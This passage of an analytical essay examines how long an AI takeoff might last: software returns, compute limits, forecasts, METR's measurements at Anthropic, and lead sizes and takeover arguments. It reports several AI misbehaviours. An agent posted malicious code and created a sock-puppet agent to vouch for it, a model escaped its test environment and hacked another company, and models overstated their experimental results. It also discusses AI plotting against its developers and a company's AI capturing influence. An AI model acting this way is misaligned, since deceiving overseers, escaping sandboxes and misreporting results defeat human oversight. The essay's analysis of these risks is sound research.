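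Several reviewers of the book believed that gradual progress would remove the problem of having to succeed on the first try. Clara Collier argued that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance at alignment. The philosopher William MacAskill complained that the book skips from current models to strong superintelligence, leaving out the period when people would learn most about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. Both objections are good replies to the claim that nobody can learn anything beforehand, but the extra chances come with systems that can't yet take over. People could succeed with every one of those systems and still lose to the first one that could. A disaster therefore wouldn't have to mean that people had tried many times and failed every time, as one alignment researcher who expected a series of growing failures thought.

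Even with more time, somebody will eventually have to rely on evidence from AI systems that could not take over when running one that could. People can avoid this only by never building such a system, which is the aim of the halt MIRI proposes, or by keeping the world strong enough that no AI or group of AIs could ever take over. Carlsmith thinks the second option is worth attempting for single systems and much harder for groups, because the world's defences will increasingly consist of AI.

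Yudkowsky admitted that the best policy depends partly on how much extra time would help. If two more years of testing were enough to find a solution that works, measures much less drastic than a worldwide shutdown could provide them. He doesn't believe two years would be enough, and he doubts that companies would take that time. Someone who disagrees with him on both points could reasonably prefer a short delay to a long halt, but would then need to know how long the transition is likely to last without a delay.

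## How long the transition may last, by models and measurements

How long a takeoff lasts depends mainly on how much research it takes to improve AI software, how much computing power researchers have for experiments, and how soon machines can make chips and do other physical work. A company can install better software on its existing chips within days, but a chip factory takes years to build. A takeoff that needs only better software could therefore be much shorter than one that also needs new factories.

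### Returns to software research

Suppose AI does all of a company's research on AI software, and the company never buys another chip. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The added researchers speed up progress, but further improvements also get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on a number usually written *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

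If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, and progress keeps speeding up without any new chips, which is called a software-only intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a machine wouldn't necessarily cause one if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

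For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two months. Twice as many AI researchers then work on the next doubling. If *r* is 1.2, that doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research, so it takes 89% as long as the first. If *r* is 0.8, it needs about 2.4 times as much research, so it takes 19% longer. The same ratios apply to every later doubling.

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | Time if *r* = 1.2 | Time if *r* = 0.8 |
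|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 8 months | 15 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 13 months | 4 years |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 17 months | 27 years |

The two cases differ enormously after twenty doublings but by only about seven months after five. Even a feedback loop that eventually fizzles out can make software 32 times as efficient in little more than a year if the first doubling is quick. The length of a takeoff therefore also depends on the unknown number of doublings between human ability and ability far beyond it.

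Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research has grown. In the round figures used by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, so training a model to a given level takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at 1, the border between an explosion and a fizzle. Other estimates of efficiency growth they cite range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole training process. With the same growth in research, *r* would be about 0.8 or 2.1, so the historical record is compatible with either outcome.

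### Computing power, chips and factories

These calculations assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research done. It might not, because AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes five months of thinking and programming and five months of running experiments. AI that thinks and programs 100 times as fast would still need just over five months. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to choose its experiments better, so that it needed fewer. This skill is part of what people call research taste, which also includes picking problems worth solving.

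Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took the rest. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results are inconclusive. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that limits on working in parallel could also delay an explosion, even after AI has automated research. A thousand researchers are not much faster than ten if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

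Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rough idea of how much a shortage of computing power would delay an intelligence explosion. They estimate that the explosion would come about a year later if companies limited research on AI capabilities to 15% of their computing power from January 2027. In their example of a company without such a limit, that share is 64%, so the limit would cut the computing power for this research by about three quarters.

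AI might also speed up only part of the research. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one stage by a factor of 100 and can't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured progress during the spurt might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

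If software can't keep the acceleration going, further growth depends on chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. AI could raise this rate by designing better chips and eventually by building and running the factories, but each round of that loop would take years at first because factories take years to build. Cotra described this slow view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Such long rounds would make a takeoff of a few months very unlikely, unless AI becomes vastly better at construction before the loop begins.

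### Three models of takeoff

Several recent models combine these quantities, building on Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model. They differ mainly in which feedback loops they include.

| Model | Main inputs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought (2025) | Returns to software research, the first speed-up from full automation, the distance to the limits of software | How many years of progress AI could fit into one |
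| AI Futures Model (2025) | AI's skill at programming, its research taste, computing power for experiments | When AI automates programming and when it becomes superintelligent |
| GATE (2025) | Investment, computing power, the share of work AI can do | Growth of world output |

Forethought, a nonprofit research group, considers only software. Its central estimate of *r* is about 1.2, with plausible values from 0.4 to 3.6. Using this range, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. Three years of progress in under a year would be very disruptive, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to get from human ability to superintelligence.

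The main weakness of Forethought's model is that its evidence comes from years in which companies kept buying chips. Many improvements to AI software only help in large training runs, so researchers with a fixed number of chips might run out of useful improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. He accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He admits that this is a guess and asks companies to publish the data.

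In the AI Futures Model, built by the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, the rest of the takeoff after AI has automated programming depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. Until late 2026, forecasters had to set that rate by judgment. *Research is exploration*, an essay criticising the model, argues that taste goes out of date as research moves on. If so, an AI that had absorbed every textbook and expert interview would know a lot about past problems but might still have to learn by experiment how to choose new ones.

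Epoch AI's GATE is the broadest of the three models. In it, as AI does more of the world's work, output rises, and investors spend part of the gains on more chips and better software. But these simulated investors foresee the future far better than real ones do. With the model's standard settings, they would have put about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, fifty times what OpenAI and its partners planned to spend over four years. GATE is useful for studying a takeoff that spreads through the economy over several years, but much less useful for one that happens within a company's data centres in six months.

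### Anthropic's faster pace and Google's steady one

The most detailed measurement of AI's effect on AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

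METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

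METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One such factor may be the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new kind of training can therefore double the pace of progress without any AI doing research.

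Readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

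Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This suggests that the share of code AI writes is not a reliable measure of how fast research is going.

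Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, seemed to give a different account in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Research may have sped up after the October figures, or he may have been counting help from AI that doesn't change the overall trend. He gave no measurement, so the October figures are better evidence.

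Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This makes it more plausible that software could drive a takeoff without many new chips. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the same progress might not have been possible without chips for experiments.

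### Testing AI as a researcher

*TasteVal*, a test published in October 2026, measures research taste separately from programming. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second AI, the same one every time, did all the programming. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits.

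Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much to reach the same score. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before that.

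The scores that models reached with the full 40 hours improved more slowly than efficiency did. Relative to the experts, these scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, efficiency would rise 16-fold but final scores by only about 77%. AI is getting much faster at reaching results that experts can already reach, but it is improving more slowly at going beyond them.

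The content of the experiments suggests why. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none had an essential component new to the research literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. None of the human submissions met this standard either, so the test may have offered little reason to invent anything. The test also gave models a clear, quick score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks were too few to be sure of the effect.

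Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to find a training method as good as one people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

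Agents have similar trouble when a task has no clear score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies based on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. These tests are evidence against an explosion in the next few months, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because AI has improved quickly on the parts of research that companies can measure.

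### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more staff or chips. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the amount of effective research, which requires each point to add about 15%.

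The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, so at that rate research productivity would have grown roughly tenfold. Anthropic's engineers reported only a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably an overestimate. But they also think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

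Their calculation left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on their test had recently doubled for every 4.6 points on the same index, almost exactly the rate the loop needs. When they added this effect, the loop could sustain itself under most of the range of assumptions Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible, but only in a company where AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers. If people still received a third of the research budget, the loop could sustain itself only in the more favourable half of that range. If experiments took more than about 30% of the budget, it would fail altogether.

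Jaffe and Sherburn also put their measurement into the AI Futures Model, using settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators. The share of simulations in which improving taste alone was enough to cause an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that choosing good problems improves as quickly as designing experiments, and that a trend less than a year old continues. The exercise still shows how strongly the model's forecasts depend on one uncertain number.

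### The range of forecasts

In February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, guessed that there was a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all the work of an AI company within four years, and a 50% chance within eight. His median guess was that progress would then become about 20 times as fast for a few months or years. At his 25th percentile, progress would be barely faster, because the AI researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments. At the other extreme, years of progress could happen in weeks.

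Greenblatt also guessed that algorithms would become 100,000 to a million times as efficient in the first year after full automation. If efficiency normally triples each year, that gain equals between ten and thirteen years of normal progress. A 20-fold pace would produce 20 years of progress if it lasted the whole year, so in his median case the pace must slow before the year ends. Even if it began to slow after six months, AI could still end up far beyond human ability.

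*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight AI experts and ten superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and found them more sceptical. The experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic a year later, whose confidence interval reaches 2.8, suggests that both groups may have been too cautious, although it measures test scores at one company.

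Some forecasts have changed quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is good evidence that AI can do very deep work, but proofs are unusually easy to check, unlike much of AI research.

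Ege Erdil, who helped build GATE, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts are mainly about when powerful AI will arrive, and a late arrival doesn't imply a long takeoff, since someone could expect twenty years of modest progress and then an explosion lasting three months.

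### Why a doubled pace leaves the duration open

METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but the length of a takeoff depends on how that speed changes. The same measured speed is compatible with very different amounts of future progress. If progress is now twice as fast as it used to be and stays at that pace, the next twelve months will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles each year, they will bring nearly three years of progress, and if it doubles every three months, almost eleven.

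A second measurement might not settle the matter quickly. If the pace at Anthropic doubled each year from 1.9 times the old rate, it would be about 2.7 times the old rate six months later. That is still inside METR's present confidence interval, so researchers could easily mistake it for no change. If the pace doubled every three months, it would reach 7.6 times the old rate in the same period. Researchers would notice that, but half a year of the takeoff would already have passed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

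The present speed-up also comes from people and AI working together. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Progress could therefore level off once AI has taken over everything except the work only people can do, or jump when AI learns to do that work too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes an early levelling-off less likely but does not show how steep the acceleration will be.

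The evidence makes both very short and very long takeoffs less likely. A takeoff lasting hours or days would require AI to make enormous gains with hardly any experiments, whereas AI now speeds up research gradually and still uses a great deal of computing power. A takeoff lasting several decades seems less likely now that one leading company's pace of progress has roughly doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind's steady trend and the models' failure to invent new methods are reasons not to dismiss such a slow takeoff.

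An intermediate takeoff of several months to a few years fits the evidence best. It could result from an intelligence explosion slowed by limited computing power, or from a strong burst of progress that later fades. A takeoff of two or three months is still possible if *r* is well above 1 and AI learns to choose experiments very efficiently.

A takeoff of several years in which AI transforms the wider economy first has become somewhat less likely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI research keeps speeding up while most firms see so little effect, the world may have less warning than the length of the takeoff suggests.

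## What follows if the transition takes months or a few years

An intermediate takeoff weakens the simple arguments for both strategies. The case for a decisive act depends on one developer getting far ahead before anyone else can respond, while the case for incremental strengthening depends on people having time to make mistakes, notice them and adapt. In a takeoff of eighteen months, rivals and governments would probably see much of what was coming but have very little time to learn by trial and error.

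### Time for one or two large decisions

Legislators who learn by trial and error have to pass a rule, see how it fails and amend it, usually several times. An eighteen-month takeoff would end before they finished the first round. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, for example, and when the law came into force in August 2024, most of its duties had yet to take effect.

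Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine that December. They could do this because researchers had already worked on the technology behind the vaccine for decades and regulators had procedures ready for testing it. An intermediate takeoff probably leaves time for one or two large decisions like that, as long as people have done most of the work beforehand.

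A developer would find it hard to keep such a takeoff secret, partly because AI systems already misbehave where outsiders can see it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers.

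It is harder to decide when to stop than to recognize a danger. During a two-year AI takeoff, a company might finish a slightly stronger model every month, and no single model would obviously be the one to stop at. The decision was clearer before the first nuclear test in 1945, when physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Everyone knew they would refuse to detonate the bomb if the answer was yes.

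A slow takeoff doesn't by itself mean that the world will be aware of the danger or that alignment will be easier. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that people who use the term often assume both. He finds it more useful to talk about milestones, such as AI that automates programming, then all AI research, then nearly the whole economy. Governments could agree in advance what to do at each one, so that reaching it would come closer to triggering a decisive response.

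### What Christiano said in 2022 and 2026

Christiano expected gradual progress but thought it might still leave little time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that most intellectuals wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. He thought this was "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance of months. He also doubted that keeping AI out of weapons would help much. He guessed that a takeover might come sooner if armies gave AI control of killer robots everywhere, but by less than a year.

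By September 2026 he was warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought much of the risk lay more than a year away.

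In an interview published a week later, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, although he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His reasons for these estimates included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

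These figures are one expert's judgement rather than the output of a model. They mostly reflect a change in his dates, since he had always expected progress to accelerate smoothly. But they fit badly with his older picture of what the world would look like by then. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, because output would not have doubled over a four-year period first. The technology could improve smoothly, as he predicted, without the years of visible economic transformation that much of the incremental strategy depends on.

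### What a six-month lead is worth

Greenblatt's median guess was that full automation would make AI progress 20 times as fast. At that speed, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival would be ahead by ten years of progress at the old rate. Greenblatt later gave a lower median on the Dwarkesh Podcast of four or five years of progress in the first year after AI matches the top human researchers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, puts the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it. The table combines these figures.

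| Lead over the nearest rival | Old progress at 4.5 times the pace | Old progress at 20 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 years | 5 years |
| 6 months | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 9 months | 3.4 years | 15 years |

AI changes a lot in ten years. In 2016 the most famous system was AlphaGo, which could only play Go, and in 2026 the leading models could design AI experiments.

However, the calculation assumes that the rival speeds up only when it reaches the same point by its own efforts. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research 20 times as fast, while the rival, half a year behind, continues at the old pace. Six months later, the rival is where the leader was at the start, and the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in ten years at the old pace.

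If both companies speed up on the same day, perhaps because the crucial method leaks, the leader is still six months ahead at the old pace, but the rival can now cover that distance in nine days. A six-month lead can therefore be worth ten years or almost nothing, depending on whether the leader can keep the cause of its speedup secret.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even without a sudden explosion, one project could gain enough power to dominate the world. By a soft takeoff, he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument, in its improved form, has four steps:

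1. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was.
2. This suggests that the lead a conqueror needs gets shorter as progress speeds up. In a soft takeoff it would be between about four months and three years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and an AI project could have one.
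4. The project could keep its lead for a few years, so it has a reasonable chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

If progress is 20 times as fast as before, the 30-year lead becomes eighteen months. A six-month lead would be long enough only if progress were 60 times as fast. So even by Kokotajlo's own standard, the usual guesses about leads and speed fall short of what world domination would require, but not by enough for anyone to feel safe.

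Kokotajlo himself found a worse problem in the fourth step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), he said he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time does not.

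In reality, projects also learn from public research. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from sources open to everyone. Those shared discoveries speed up both the leader and its rival. The leader pulls slightly further ahead, but its rival needs much less time to reach the leader's current level.

The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the leader starts six months ahead and advances at 20 times the old pace for six months, while the rival gets all the public discoveries immediately but makes none of its own. That last assumption favors the leader.

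| Share of the leader's progress that is private | Lead after six months, in old progress | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 1 month |
| 30% | 3.5 years | 3 months |
| 50% | 5.5 years | about 7 months |

The leader's lead shrinks in calendar time unless it can keep nearly half of its progress private. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. At a steady 20-fold pace, that company would need almost five years, longer than an intermediate takeoff, to build up a 30-year lead.

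The weakest part of the argument may be the 30-year yardstick. It comes from countries that were ahead in ships, guns, factories and medicine, whereas an AI company's lead is mostly in software. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested imagining a single company sent 30 years back in time. Such a company would be extremely rich, but it is much less clear that it could defeat an army.

### Theft, imitation and the state

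Christiano's main reply in 2019 was that a project that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than rivals that do, so it can afford fewer chips. If AI is making the whole economy grow very fast, the investors who can afford to support a secretive project this year may be relatively poor in three years. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Both answers are good and make hoarding look more feasible than Christiano suggested.

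Theft is a more serious threat to a lead. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. A thief who copied the trained model itself could gain ten years of past progress at once. The reported breaches are evidence against Kokotajlo's earlier argument that spies would achieve less in a takeoff than they did during the Industrial Revolution, when they had decades and a whole economy to steal from. He argued that AI would speed up hacking, but human spies would not win promotion inside a rival company any faster.

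One reader in 2019 doubted that a slower team would have time to learn how to use stolen code. The lack of time would be an obstacle with ordinary software, but a team that had also stolen the model could ask it to explain the code.

Stolen software is useful only to someone with the chips to run it. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had the shipyards to build similar ships and began its first the next year, so the race largely started again. A country with plenty of chips could catch up in the same way after stealing software. A lead in chips and factories therefore lasts longer than a lead in algorithms, and states can control chips and factories more easily than a company can.

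This fits the one point on which Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo expected that if a company became too successful, it would attract attention, and a government would then take it over, tax it or copy it.

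But he also pointed out that a company doesn't need to fight a state to control it. The company could use AI to lobby, organise activists and gain influence from inside, probably after its own AI had taken control of the company. An intermediate takeoff gives governments time to respond to an open threat, so an ambitious AI would have good reason to avoid looking like one.

In a takeoff of a year or two, a private company would need luck to gain a decisive advantage. It would have to prevent theft, keep most of its discoveries private, and avoid or capture its government. A state that controlled most of the world's chips would have a better chance. Many companies could have a lead too short to let them dominate the world but long enough to use for something else.

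### Handing alignment research to AI

Ten years of progress at the old rate could include ten years of alignment research. In the August 2025 discussion of MIRI's essay, Greenblatt illustrated this with a hypothetical company whose AI outperforms the top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, but is not much more capable than it needs to be to do so. The company puts 20% of its resources into aligning future systems and 80% into making them more capable.

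He guessed that such a company might have AI doing about three million years of human labour per calendar year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. That means about 60,000 copies, since the labour figure already includes the speed. A fifth of them, or 12,000, work on alignment. In two months, the company gets the equivalent of roughly 10,000 experts working for eight years. In six months, it gets about 25 years of their work.

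The AI also improves in the meantime. Greenblatt thought people would probably still be safe once the systems were about five times as productive, when another two months would add about 40 years of work by the same number of experts. He concluded that anyone who still expected disaster must think that takeoff is very fast or that alignment is extremely difficult, though he allowed that they might instead think alignment research depends heavily on computing power.

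The example assumes that the first systems are already almost perfectly aligned and try hard at open-ended work even when nobody can easily check it. A contributor to the MIRI essay objected that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Methods that work on current models might not work on an AI that can do philosophy better than its overseers, and aligning that AI could be most of the problem.

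Greenblatt accepted that the first alignment step might fail. He put about a 40% chance on AI of this ability plotting against its developers if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Overall, he guessed there was about a 35% chance that plotting would start only later and that people would also have enough time to hand over the research successfully. He would not have believed anyone who claimed the approach carried less than a 3% risk, at least if it did not keep the option of a long pause.

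Experiments could also slow the work down, because a company with millions of years of AI labour would have very little computing power for each of those years. Greenblatt replied that theoretical work needs few experiments and can make use of a great deal of thinking. But theoretical work is also the hardest kind to check, so *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests automating experimental research first and using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. This order is sensible, but it starts with the research that needs more of the scarce computing power.

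Adding up years of labour can be misleading too. Twelve thousand copies of one AI may have the same ideas and miss the same errors, so they could achieve far less than 12,000 different experts. The eight years of uninterrupted thought are a more reliable gain than the number of copies.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions whether human and AI research should be added together. In the additive model, success depends on the total amount of research done by humans and AI. If people do 1,000 researcher-years of work before the handover and the AI does about 100,000 in its first two months, the human work adds only 1%.

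In the multiplicative model, human experts become managers who direct AI researchers as professors direct graduate students. The result depends on the quality of the direction multiplied by the amount of labour. If the earlier 1,000 years of work made the direction twice as good, it would double the value of everything the AI did afterwards. Greenblatt's systems are supposed to need no such direction. But if people still had to decide whether the AI's theories were right, the multiplicative model would be closer to the truth. The model is also a strong reason to do difficult human research now instead of leaving it all for AI.

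### Spending a lead on safety

A leading company could use part of its lead to work on alignment. Suppose it is six months ahead when it reaches the stage in Greenblatt's example. It could stop making its AI more capable for two months, put all 60,000 copies to work on alignment, and still be four months ahead. That would provide about 500,000 years of labour instead of 100,000. Such a pause would be a partial step in the incremental sense.

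Even a nine-day lead would give an AI working at 50 times human speed the equivalent of more than a year to think. But the people judging its conclusions would still have only nine days, so a short lead is worth much less if the company doesn't already trust its AI.

Christiano's main worry in 2026 was that companies could not safely use their leads to slow down. In the interview with Patel, he said that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, somebody would quite likely steal the system or the methods for building it. A less careful rival would then continue from the same point, and the company would have gained nothing by waiting.

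Christiano therefore wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. According to Constantin, he thought the security work would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. That is at least as long as the lead, so a company that began to improve its security only when it wanted to slow down could lose its whole lead before it finished. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view, but he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

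Better security makes it harder to hold companies back by other means, because a company that is secure against theft is also harder for outsiders to watch. Such a company would also be better able to build up the kind of private lead Kokotajlo described. Security allows a company to use its lead to work on safety, but doesn't make it more likely to do so.

### Slowing down at a chosen level

Developers or countries could also agree to slow down together once AI reached a certain level of ability. Ideally, AI at that level would be good enough to help greatly with alignment but too weak to overpower its developers. It's unclear whether such a level exists. A pivotal act raises a similar question, but this one is somewhat easier because AI doesn't need to be strong enough to stop every other project if governments are doing that.

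AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries become confident in their systems without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

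The agreement would forbid rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so progress would stay closer to its historical pace. Companies would have to publish their research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Unlike the halt MIRI wants, it sets a date for building superintelligence, so someone would still have to get through the first critical try, but with ten more years to prepare.

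Publishing research seems to conflict with Christiano's advice that companies protect their algorithms from theft. The two may be compatible if governments limit the pace of development first. Openness would then let each side check the other, and nobody would have to fear a secret lead. But publishing everything while the race continued would only help the most reckless developer catch up.

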